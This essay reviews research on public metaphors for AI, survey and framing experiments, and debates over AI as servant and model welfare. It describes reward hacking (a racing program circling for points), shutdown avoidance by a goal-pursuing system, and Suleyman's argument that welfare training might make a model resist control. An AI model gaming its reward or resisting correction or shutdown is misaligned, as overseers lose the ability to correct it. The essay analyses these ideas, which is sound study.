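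The study appeared in *Communications Psychology* in January 2026 as "Metaphors of AI indicate that people increasingly perceive AI as warm and human-like". Accounts of this version differ on competence. In *Metaphors for AI*, a review on the blog Making Science Public, the linguist Brigitte Nerlich reports that perceived competence declined. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the consulting company OwnYourAI, reports that Americans increasingly see AI as "warm and competent", though it gives the same increases of 34% for human-likeness and 41% for warmth.

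Nerlich's account is more plausible because it matches the 8% fall in perceived competence reported in the earlier version. The company has probably merged two findings from that version: Americans generally saw AI as warm and competent, and over the year they came to see it as warmer and more human-like. The first finding is consistent with the fall, since perceived competence can decline and still be high.

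Both accounts also say the changes followed the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which is true but doesn't show that ChatGPT caused them. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and the survey began in May 2023, so there are no answers from before its release for comparison. The survey also sampled different people each month, so it can't show whether any individual switched metaphors.

### Different groups, different metaphors

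Women and non-binary people used metaphors that portrayed AI as more human-like but less warm and competent than men's metaphors did. They more often mentioned robots and genies, while men more often mentioned teachers, search engines and computers. Non-white participants' metaphors portrayed AI as more human-like, warmer and more competent than white participants' metaphors did. Non-white participants more often compared AI to a genie or a god, while white participants more often compared it to a search engine. People aged 38 and over were more likely to call AI a friend, while younger adults more often compared it to a search engine, genie, mirror, animal or child.

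Women trusted AI less than men did and were less willing to adopt it. Non-white and older participants trusted it more. The researchers had not expected the results for race and age, since an earlier survey had found that race made no difference and that older people trusted AI less.

Cheng and colleagues worry that groups who see AI as human-like or magical may rely on it too much. The concern is reasonable for the older and non-white participants, but it fits women poorly, since they used human-like metaphors more and trusted AI less.

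### Metaphors and trust

The researchers then checked how well people's metaphors predicted their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. Gender, race, age, survey date and how often people used AI together accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors accounted for another 3%, and then adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence accounted for a further 6%, for a total of 21%. For willingness to adopt AI, the same three steps accounted for about 10%, 2% and 5%, for a total of 18% after rounding.

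Together, the metaphors and the scores make a real but moderate contribution to predicting trust and adoption. The study's abstract describes metaphors and perceptions as strong predictors, but the totals it gives as evidence also include the contributions of how much people use AI, who they are and when they answered. Those other factors account for more than half of each total.

People who called AI a thief trusted it noticeably less, and those who called it a god or a brain trusted it more. Those who called it a god mostly meant a source of knowledge, and apparently a reassuring one. If religious comparisons mainly expressed fear, one would expect the people who called AI a god to trust it less.

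The survey is correlational, so it doesn't show that metaphors cause trust, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that participants gave their metaphor before answering the questions about trust. Someone who had just written that AI steals from artists might rate it as less trustworthy than they otherwise would. The analysis covered trust and adoption, but not how dangerous people think AI is or whether they want laws to restrict it.

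A smaller study found that teenagers volunteer similar metaphors. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* (2026), 332 students completed the same kind of sentence about generative AI, which produces text or images. A library or book was the most common answer (18.4%), followed by a brain or human (17.8%), a teacher (12.3%) and an assistant (12.0%). One student called it a friend "because it is always there for us". Libraries and teachers were several times more common than in the American survey, as might be expected among students. People seem to compare AI with whatever else does the job they use it for.

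### What journalists write

Researchers who study news coverage have often counted things other than metaphors, so journalists can't be compared exactly with the public. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University searched a database of news writing from around the world for language that humanises AI. Draisey (2026), in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*, reports that they were surprised to find that journalists did not typically describe AI in human terms.

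This evidence suggests that the press does not constantly write about AI as a person. But a story can cast AI as a rebel without many humanising words. An article about engineers losing control of a system suggests a rebel even if every sentence is technically careful. Readers may also remember one striking headline longer than many neutral mentions.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 12,924 English-language news articles about AI published since 2022 in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and used language models to infer the moral of each story. North American stories leaned more towards caution than those from elsewhere, and negative coverage was more concentrated in some industries than others. However, a cautionary story, such as a report on a faulty hiring program, can warn readers without using metaphors like the demon or the rebel. The regional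 comparison is also limited because Chinese outlets that publish in English presumably write largely for foreigners.

The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts American coverage of AI into four competing narratives, based on whether people think AI is good or bad, how well they think it works, and how fast they expect it to improve and spread. In "Hype", AI is good, powerful and advancing quickly, and will soon cure diseases and make everyone rich. In "Doom", AI is just as powerful and advancing just as quickly, but it is a threat that could even cause human extinction. "Denial" and "Normalcy" cover the views that AI is less powerful or will change things more slowly, and Normalcy is the more moderate of the two.

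The scheme shows why counting alarming words isn't enough. Hype and Doom agree that AI will soon be extremely powerful, so a reader who switches between them only has to change their mind about whether that is good. A god fits Hype, and a demon fits Doom. Denial has no obvious counterpart among the five characters, because people don't fear or worship a machine they think doesn't work.

Morris doesn't count how often each narrative appears or test its effects on readers. She argues that Doom stories may lead people to overestimate the chance of very unlikely events. Her argument depends on the events being very unlikely, which is part of what the two sides dispute. Morris herself quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton putting the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or even 50%.

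Her account of one episode is more persuasive. In 2023, many scientists and company leaders signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some of them may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period. Headlines made it sound as though experts thought extinction might be near.

The metaphor of AI as a rebel is easiest to find in reports of security incidents. In October 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* advised reporters on how to avoid exaggerating the humanity of machines. The column suggests that the phrase "go rogue" is common, but doesn't show how common. "Rogue" implies that a system has abandoned its duty, when it may have followed a badly written instruction too literally.

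Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that panic about rogue minds and utopian promises both rely on broken metaphors, which misdirect public concern and derail regulation. Fears about safety dominated public discussion of AI in September 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and the public resignation of a researcher at Anthropic, another AI company. That month, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. His remark shows that such language reaches the highest levels of politics, but Sinha's claim about its effects would need separate evidence.

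### Nerlich's review and the missing safety metaphors

Nerlich surveyed dozens of academic papers and other publications on AI metaphors, mostly from 2025. Researchers studying the media repeatedly found AI described as a human, an animal or a natural force, and its development described as a war, a race or a dance. Describing AI as a flood implies that nobody in particular is to blame for it, whereas describing its development as a race implies that companies and countries are responsible and makes losing the natural worry. Trump's remark is a metaphor for AI's development.

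Other writers use duller language. Researchers who studied the European Union's AI Act, its main law on AI, found general metaphors such as a journey or a tool. Even a dull metaphor can shift responsibility. Nerlich cites an argument from a radiology paper that calling AI an "assistant" or "ally" implies that the software has moral agency and lets responsibility shift away from the doctor. Calling it a "tool" keeps responsibility with the doctor. She also argues that "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, can shift blame from the developers to the model.

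Several of the researchers she reviews arrange metaphors on a scale that runs from tools through organisms and humans to mythical beings. Metaphors nearer the mythical end, such as "overlord" and "sorcerer", also express more anxiety about control. In the American survey, however, gods were among the warmest metaphors, and people who chose them trusted AI more. Perhaps scholars collect the frightening mythical beings because they are more interesting, while most people who compare AI to a mythical being are thinking of getting help with a question.

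Nerlich found no academic analysis devoted to the metaphors of AI safety, such as "guardrails" and "alignment". She wrote her review with some help from an AI model and has since updated it, so she may have missed a recent paper. The gap is still surprising, because these words also carry implications. A guardrail keeps a car on the road, so the metaphor implies that the road leads somewhere worth going and that the driver can keep driving. Nerlich quotes a quip by Jack Stilgoe, who asked whether guardrails help if we are on a dangerous path, or whether we should find another path. "Alignment" means making an AI system's aims match what people intend. The word suggests adjusting a wheel until it points the right way, and leaves out the disagreement over which way is right.

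Readers who would dismiss a description of AI as a demon may accept "guardrails" without noticing that it is also a metaphor. A survey experiment could test whether the word makes them less worried about AI development by comparing it with an alternative such as "brakes", which suggests that stopping is possible.

### Where the press and the public differ

The public's metaphors were getting warmer while North American news leaned towards caution. Making Science Public (2025), another of Nerlich's posts, describes writers also becoming more critical. Early metaphors presented AI as magical, helpful (a digital companion) or powerful but controllable (a Swiss Army knife). As companies promoted chatbots to the general public, more critical metaphors followed, including the black box, Pandora's box and the "stochastic parrot", which strings words together by probability without understanding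 them. This is an informed observer's impression rather than a count of articles. Even so, if people simply absorbed the mood of what they read, we might expect their own metaphors to have become colder.

They might not have, for several reasons. People may learn more about AI from using it than from reading about it, and companies market their products as assistants. Many people may also read little news about AI. Or they may think of the chatbot on their phone as a helpful assistant and the technology in the headlines as something more alarming. A question that allows only one comparison will then record only the assistant.

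Some differences arise because journalists and the public use metaphors for different purposes. People don't need a "race" metaphor to explain how a chatbot answers a question, and none of the 20 groups of public metaphors is about a race. A journalist writing about competition between the United States and China can hardly avoid it. Reporters also write about AI mostly when something has happened, and routine uses such as summarising an email aren't news. A fairer comparison would ask people to finish a second sentence, "The danger from AI is like … because …", and then find out what they had been reading.

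## What do people expect of an AI described as a servant?

About 8% of the metaphors in the American survey compared AI to an assistant, a politer word for a servant. People imagined tools that could do a servant's work long before computers. In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle described shuttles that wove cloth and plectrums that played the lyre on their own. With such tools, he wrote, craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. Elsewhere he called the slave a living tool, which is the reverse of the modern metaphor that describes a tool as a person.

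The usual name for a mechanical servant, "robot", comes from *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek first performed in 1921. The word derives from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. In the play, a factory makes artificial people and sells them as cheap workers, and its manager promises that nobody will have to work any more. A visitor from a League of Humanity wants to free them. Most people remember the robots' later revolt, but the play is also about whether it is decent to own them at all.

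Companies now sell chatbots as "assistants", a word that doesn't suggest ownership. A human assistant has a job description, an employer and some right to say no. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as an assistant might therefore take a refusal more calmly than someone who thinks of it as a servant.

### Bryson's argument for the word "slave"

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson deliberately chose the harshest version of the metaphor. *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) argues that servants are useful as long as nobody is dehumanised, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, that it is right for people to own robots, and that it would be wrong to let people think their robots are persons. By "slaves" she means "servants you own", as opposed to people you own. Her definition of a robot covers anything artificial that turns perception into action in the real world, including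 a digital assistant that listens and talks.

Bryson's main concern is responsibility. When a tool causes damage, the operator is normally at fault, or the manufacturer if the tool was badly made. Bryson wants the same rule for robots, including armed ones. She compares blaming a robot to blaming only the privates for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the US-run prison in Iraq, when the chain of command had created the conditions they worked in. She also describes a train skipping an unstaffed station early on a Sunday morning, with nobody there to apologise or call a taxi to the airport. The railway has saved on wages and lowered the standard of service that passengers can hold it to.

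She also worries about time and money. People have a limited capacity for relationships, and she thinks the hours they spend socialising with a machine are mostly time they would otherwise spend with other people. She allows for exceptions, since isolated elderly people are healthier with a dog and might benefit from a robot too.

In her scheme, builders have a duty to make robots that nobody owes anything. They should constantly back up a robot's memory elsewhere and mass-produce its body, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a fire. They should also make it look as little like a human as possible. It follows that building a robot to which we did owe something would be wrong.

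One objection is that the word makes domination seem normal, and Bryson came to accept a version of this. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) explains that she had assumed everyone agrees humans cannot be slaves, so she thought the word obviously marked robots as inhuman. Audiences thought of the history of human slavery instead, and she stopped using the line in talks. Speakers can't choose what their listeners will pick up from a metaphor. Bryson still holds the underlying view, and says that the robots in *R.U.R.* are really modified clones, which it would be wrong to own.

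Other philosophers object that some future robots might matter morally, in which case their service would be "a new form of slavery". Petersen, who summarises the position this way, rejects it. He thinks people could one day build artificial persons, and that it could be permissible to design them to enjoy serving. Bryson would presumably think this worse than the problem it solves, because it creates the kind of being she wants builders to avoid.

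Another objection is that "servant" or "tool" misdescribes systems that act on their own. In *Robots are not just tools* (2017), the roboticist Tony Prescott argues that new machines may combine features of tools with mental capacities once found only in animals, and that people treat robots as more than tools even when they can see how mechanical the robots are. Bryson answers that an autonomous robot does have its own motives, but humans choose them.

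Bryson is right to hold humans responsible, because they cause an AI system to have whatever aims it has. But she is wrong to be confident that robots will simply have the goals we give them, because people can cause a system to have aims they didn't choose, as happens in misalignment.

"Servant" is also probably not the best word for Bryson's purpose, because most people would blame a human servant who steals. The radiology paper that Nerlich cites raises the same worry about "assistant". "Tool", which Bryson also uses, fits her argument better.

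### When obedience is the danger

If the main danger from a servant is disobedience, then a perfectly obedient one should be safe. Two familiar kinds of story suggest otherwise.

In Goethe's ballad *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), which Disney's film *Fantasia* made famous, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water for a bath. He has forgotten the word that stops it, so the house floods. When he splits the broom with an axe, both halves carry water. The spell ends only when his master returns.

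Genies can go wrong in two ways. Aladdin's genie obeys whoever holds the lamp, including a magician who gets it by trickery. Safety researchers would call this misuse. In stories about three wishes, the trouble is usually that the wish comes true in a way the wisher never wanted. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), which has no genie but works the same way, a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

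The mathematician Norbert Wiener used such stories in 1960 to warn about automation. He advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In a well-known example from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course.

| Step | The apprentice's broom | The racing program |
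|---|---|---|
| What the person wants | A full bath | A boat that finishes the race quickly |
| What the person specifies | Fetch water | Score points |
| What is missing | When to stop | That points matter only as a sign of good racing |
| What happens | The house floods | The boat circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly |
| How it ends | The master returns | The researchers notice and can change the reward |

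The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, yet it scored about 20% higher on average than human players. It was an excellent servant by the only standard used in its training, which was the score.

The cases differ most in the last row. Researchers can restart a game, but a system that moves money or runs equipment may do damage that nobody can undo. It might also be hard to stop, though not because it wants freedom. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot told to fetch the coffee can't do so if it is switched off. A system that pursues a task single-mindedly therefore has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

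The stories mislead in other respects. A genie often twists a wish out of spite, but the racing program had none. The broom is a better comparison, but it knows nothing about baths, while a current chatbot can explain that they overflow. Even a system that understands what people want may not do it, because training may have rewarded something else. The master's return is also too comforting, because he already knows the right spell, whereas nobody yet has a reliable method for aligning AI.

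### Surveys on subservience and respect

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that promotes concern for all beings capable of feeling, asked Americans whether AI should serve humans. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) put 86 questions to 1,232 adults in November and December 2021, using quotas and weights to match the US population. The statements included "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans", which was inspired by Bryson's chapter, and "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect". The survey defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering.

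Pauketat and colleagues found that 80.06% agreed with the first statement and 74.91% with the second. These figures count "somewhat agree" as agreement and leave out people who chose "no opinion".

In a later paper, *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) give different numbers. They write that 71% of Americans believe sentient AIs deserve respectful treatment while 85% "insist" that AIs should stay subservient, and they credit both figures to the Sentience Institute's 2023 work. The 71% matches the institute's announcement of its 2023 results, *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*. The 85% is five points above the 2021 figure. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) surveyed a new sample of 1,169 adults in April and May 2023 for *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. They found significant changes in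 only nine of 93 comparisons, and subservience isn't among those they name. By either figure, a large majority agreed that AIs should be subservient, but "insist" is too strong a word for people who may have only somewhat agreed.

The two results are fairly easy to reconcile, although Eriksson and colleagues call them a contradiction. The statement about respect concerns sentient AIs, which most respondents did not think existed yet, while the one about subservience concerns AIs in general. Respect is also compatible with service, since many people think a waiter should take their order and deserves courtesy.

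The figures also don't show that most people hold both views. About 14% of those surveyed had no opinion on subservience, so the 80% of the rest who agreed were about 69% of the whole sample. On the questions about how to treat sentient AIs, an average of 17% had no opinion. If the question about respect was typical, about 62% of the whole sample agreed with it. The share who agreed with both could then be anywhere from 31% to 62%.

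The word "sentient" seems to affect people's answers a good deal. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis surveyed another 1,099 adults between May and July 2023 for *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (2023) and dropped the word from several statements. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) compares the answers with those from the main 2023 survey.

| Statement | Agree, all AIs | Agree, sentient AIs |
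|---|---|---|
| They deserve to be treated with respect | 55.7% | 71.1% |
| Torturing them is wrong | 60.7% | 76.4% |
| Re-programming them without their consent is wrong | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| I support granting them legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% |
| I support campaigns against their exploitation | 53.0% | 55.8% |

This is close to a survey experiment, except that the two groups answered different questionnaires, one mostly about morality and the other mostly about risk. The surrounding questions may account for part of each gap. Only the last gap is too small to be statistically reliable. "Exploitation" already implies that something is wrong, so adding "sentient" may make little difference.

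People also seem less comfortable with servants who can feel. In the main 2023 survey, 47.9% supported a global ban on using sentient AIs for labour without their consent. Many would prefer Bryson's solution, which is not to build such systems. The Sentience Institute reports that 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI.

The evidence that people want AI to be subservient because they fear it is mixed. In 2021, people who found AI more threatening tended to agree more that it should be subservient. But in the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found no clear relationship between support for subservience and either the attitudes to risk or the moral attitudes they measured. Many people may think it obvious that machines should do what we want, whether or not they are worried about AI.

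Wanting obedience is also different from expecting it. Only 27% trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of current and future versions.

### Do labels change expectations and trust?

To find out whether a label can change such opinions, researchers have given people the same machine under different descriptions.

In 1996, Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon had 56 people work on a problem with a computer. Those told that they and the computer depended on each other as a team thought its information was better and friendlier, and changed their own answers more to match it. A shared team identity alone had no effect. This suggests that the word "teammate" affects people when it conveys something about how the work will go, and much less when it is only a name. However, the sample was small, and few people at the time had much experience of conversing with computers.

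In 2019, James Walliser and colleagues compared treating a machine as a teammate with treating it as a tool. Treating it as a teammate improved how participants felt and behaved towards it, but the pairs performed no better. In a second study, performance rose after participants did a team-building exercise. Warmer feelings towards a machine could reduce safety if people check a teammate's work less carefully than a tool's output.

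Describing an AI as highly competent can make people rate it lower after they use it. Pranav Khadpe and colleagues described a chatbot to 260 people using metaphors that implied more or less competence, such as a trained professional or a toddler. Human operators secretly wrote all the chatbot's replies without knowing which metaphor each person had seen. After using it, people who had expected less competence rated the chatbot higher and were more willing to cooperate with it. In a separate study, people who hadn't yet used the system were more eager to try it when the metaphor implied competence and warmth. A company that advertises its AI as an expert butler may therefore attract customers and then disappoint them.

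Product names can also affect what people think is safe. In 2019, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, which it identified by name but not by manufacturer. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figure was 33% or lower for the others, such as "ProPILOT Assist" and "Traffic Jam Assist". All five systems required an attentive driver. People seem to understand from "Assist" that they are still in charge, which is the effect Bryson wanted "slave" to have. But many drivers already knew Autopilot from news about Tesla, so the company's reputation may explain part of the gap.

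### The 2026 dispute over model welfare

Bryson assumed that builders could tell whether they had made something we have moral obligations to, but Anthropic isn't sure that it can. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its model Claude, which it uses in training and which describes the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have. In it, the company says it does not know whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning something whose interests count morally, but considers the issue "live enough to warrant caution".

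In October Anthropic went further and announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective 12 November. Business Standard reported that month in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* that the ban covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, or research. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to its products, including the customers of businesses that build on Claude.

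Bryson attributes an earlier version of this reasoning to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who favoured caution because of the harm of trivialising a being that really can feel. If Claude feels nothing, users lose very little from the ban, only the freedom to be cruel for no purpose.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, thinks this kind of caution carries a much greater risk. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, published three weeks before Anthropic announced the ban, states that AIs are not conscious and calls them "internally hollow" engines designed to follow instructions. His argument about control doesn't depend on that claim. It begins with Anthropic's statement that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour. If Claude learns from the constitution that it may be conscious and may deserve moral consideration, he expects it to act as though it were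 entitled to freedoms and protections. Humans may then be unable to control a system that is also more capable than they are. By December, EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) was reporting that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) covers the same dispute.

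*R.U.R.* has almost the same plot. A visitor who pities the robots persuades a scientist at the factory to make them more human, and the robots then revolt. The similarity makes Suleyman's prediction easy to imagine, which is a reason to check it carefully.

The weak point in Suleyman's argument is the step from a document that expresses uncertainty about moral status to a model that demands rights. Suleyman treats this step as easy to see, but it is a prediction about training that researchers could test. They could train two copies of a model, one with the passages about moral status and one without, and compare how each responds to correction and shutdown. The constitution also includes an instruction to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and its effect on Claude will depend on how this instruction and the passages about moral status combine. But Anthropic can't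 be certain that the instruction will always outweigh those passages, and Suleyman is right that the stakes rise as models become more capable.

His argument applies more directly to the constitution than to the ban, because the constitution shapes the model while the ban is a rule for users. However, later models may learn about the ban from their training data.

Concern for AI welfare could also weaken control by changing what the public will accept. In the 2023 surveys, opposition to re-programming AIs without their consent was about 15 points higher when the statement specified that the AIs were sentient. Re-programming is one of the main ways to correct a system that has learned the wrong aims. If more people came to believe that chatbots can feel, developers might face more resistance to correcting them.

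## Does the story of the rebelling machine make people more afraid?

Suleyman's fear that a model might come to demand freedoms fits an old kind of story, in which people make a being and lose control of it when it turns on them. The standard version has four parts: creation, subjection, awakening and revolt.

In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a student named Victor Frankenstein builds a living creature and flees in disgust on the night it wakes. The creature learns to speak by secretly watching a family, who reject it when it shows itself. It then asks Frankenstein for a companion. He starts to make one but destroys it, and the creature kills his closest friend and his bride. Creation, awakening and revolt are all in the novel, but the creature is never anyone's servant, and its grievance is neglect. Later writers added the subjection, as Čapek did in *R.U.R.*

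*The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels have all four parts. As *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018) summarises the plot, a defence company builds a computer system called Skynet for the US military, to remove human error and slow reactions. Skynet spreads to millions of servers and becomes self-aware. When its creators try to switch it off, it concludes that humans are a threat and sets out to exterminate them, partly with human-like robots called Terminators.

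Audiences may side with the rebelling machines. *Enslaved Minds*, a chapter on AI and slavery in fiction, compares *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels with the history of slave revolts. It argues that we might consider intelligent machines justified in breaking free, just as human slaves were. Readers who agree may conclude that we should treat machines better, while those who side with the humans may want to keep machines weak.

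### Hopes that turn into fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted the ideas in 300 works of fiction and nonfiction into four hopes, each paired with a fear. Control separates each hope from its fear. People hope, for example, that AI will give them power over others ("dominance") and fear that it will turn against them ("uprising"). Skynet fits this pair closely because it starts out as a weapon.

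In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then turned each hope and fear into a statement and showed all eight to 1,078 people in the UK. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

| Hope or fear | Statement, shortened | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Medicine could let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
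| Inhumanity | We become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Ease | Computers do more tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Machines replace the need for humans | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation | We prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
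| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

The 45% who were concerned about "uprising" were not necessarily afraid of a revolt. The full statement was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which doesn't mention machines turning on anyone. Someone could find this worrying because they dislike the idea of software deciding who gets a loan.

The table also gives some evidence that people don't just fear whichever story they hear most. Only 20% had heard the alienation story, but 51% found it concerning, while 53% had heard the ease story and only 13% found it concerning. Across the eight statements, the correlation between familiarity and concern is about 0.03. This correlation compares stories, not people, and there are only eight of them, but a strong link would probably have shown up.

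Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, 25% mentioned robots and 7.7% expressed anxiety, sometimes in a single word such as "creepy". Only 14 referred to fiction, two of whom named *The Terminator*. Among people with lower incomes and less education, 39% had heard of the idea of an AI uprising, compared with 47% of the others. This surprised Cave and colleagues, because British tabloids often illustrate AI news with pictures of the Terminator.

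British worries have grown since then. *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a UK government survey carried out after chatbots became popular, found that a growing share of people expected AI to harm society overall, and people still often called it "scary". Awareness and self-reported understanding of AI had risen too. Another British survey, covered in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, found real concern about jobs, particularly entry-level ones. These surveys suggest that people can become more afraid of AI without hearing more about killer robots.

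### Testing the Pandora's box frame

Most experiments on this subject use what media researchers call the Pandora's box frame, which presents a technology as something its makers released and can no longer control. Researchers also call it the Frankenstein or runaway science frame, although these names suggest different causes. Frankenstein's creature has a grievance, but the evils that escape from Pandora's box do not, and a runaway train has no mind. Experiments on this frame therefore test the idea of lost control, which is only part of the rebellion story.

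In March 2018, Obozintsev gave 176 American students one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. One version had only the introduction. The social progress version added benefits, such as better medical treatment. The Pandora's box version added dangers, such as insurers raising fees for customers who seemed depressed and employers reprimanding bored staff. The fourth version added both the benefits and the dangers. The students then rated their hope, enthusiasm, worry and fear, and answered questions about how safe AI is and whether it could threaten the human race.

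Neither frame had a detectable effect by itself on any of these answers. The one significant result was that students who read about both the benefits and the dangers felt more positive. Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the benefits more believable. This is possible, but she ran about 30 tests, so one or two should have been significant by chance.

We can't learn much about the rebellion story from the study, because no machine rebels in the article. Learning that an insurer might misuse emotion software gives readers a reason to distrust insurers. With about 88 students on each side of a comparison, the study was also too small to reliably detect effects below about d = 0.42, roughly four times the average for political metaphors in the meta-analysis by Brugman and colleagues. Obozintsev also didn't check whether the students had read the article.

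She asked students what they thought of when they heard about AI. Whichever version they had read, most described a threat to humanity, with answers such as "Robots taking over the world" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies". She suggests that such associations may be so ingrained that one more warning adds nothing.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran a much larger test with a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read a sentence saying that AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", some read both, and some read neither. The researchers also randomly assigned the pictures:

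- no picture
- an Amazon Echo Dot and the Siri logo
- two friendly-looking real robots
- the Skynet logo, a Terminator, and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film

Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI. Bingaman and colleagues reversed the scores for the question about a ban and averaged the three answers into a scale from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

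| Text | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| No frame | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

The difference between the social progress and Pandora's box groups was statistically significant but small (d = 0.17). Neither group differed significantly from people who read no frame. The frightening Pandora's box sentence may still have had an effect. The gap between that group and the no-frame group was 0.09 points, or a d of about 0.1, which is close to the average for political metaphors. A study with about 480 people per group would usually miss an effect of that size.

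The pictures made no significant difference overall and mattered only in combination with the text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw Skynet and Ultron with the Pandora's box sentence, and highest (2.70) among those who saw the Echo Dot and Siri with the social progress sentence. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a matching sentence helps people work out what a picture implies about AI. Without one, a picture of the Terminator may just remind them of a film they enjoyed.

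The half-point gap between these two groups probably exaggerates the effect. There were 16 combinations of text and picture, with about 120 people in each. Even if neither text nor pictures had any effect, the highest and lowest groups would typically differ by about 0.3 points. The combination of text and pictures was statistically significant (p = 0.01), so there is probably some real effect, but adding a Terminator to an alarming headline would probably move readers by less than half a point. The experiment also measured support for AI, since people can be frightened of a technology and still want their country to develop it.

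A survey experiment on the phrase "killer robots" tests the language of the rebelling machine more directly. Campaigners use the phrase for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and their opponents accuse them of scaremongering. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young report on the political science site Good Authority that the phrase did not increase opposition to these weapons among the 1,000 Americans surveyed. Asking people about science fiction films first also made no significant difference overall. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter concludes that people fear killer robots because the weapons are scary, not because of the name.

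People who had seen many science fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if the researchers asked them about the films first. Carpenter and Young think films may affect political attitudes only when the audience is deeply immersed.

### What viewing habits can show

Reading one sentence and seeing a picture is a weak substitute for growing up with *The Terminator*. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) studied longer exposure in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. In March 2020 they asked 1,936 people how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about technology. About six months later they interviewed 1,205 of them again to see whose support for AI had changed.

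After the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, education and politics, people who often watched science fiction were neither more nor less supportive of AI than others at the start. Watching it didn't predict a change over the six months either. However, people who followed technology news nearly every day became about 0.3 points more supportive than those who rarely followed it. News coverage at the time was mostly favourable. Of the 114 stories that Brewer and colleagues checked, 55% used a social progress frame and 33% used a Pandora's box frame.

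The researchers also asked what first came to mind when people thought about AI. About 13% gave an answer that fitted the Pandora's box frame, including 56 people (3%) who mentioned AI taking over or the end of the world. Another 35 (2%) mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet. These figures make it less likely that Obozintsev's students were typical. People who gave a Pandora's box answer supported AI less than others did, but people who mentioned science fiction did not support it less.

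Science fiction did matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans were later more supportive of AI than people who didn't watch it (2.89 compared with 2.30). But among science fiction fans, those who regularly talked about technology were later less supportive than those who never did (1.77 compared with 2.65). Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news makes the menacing films seem implausible, while people talking about technology dwell on the most dramatic ones. Both are reasonable guesses. However, these combinations together explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in later attitudes.

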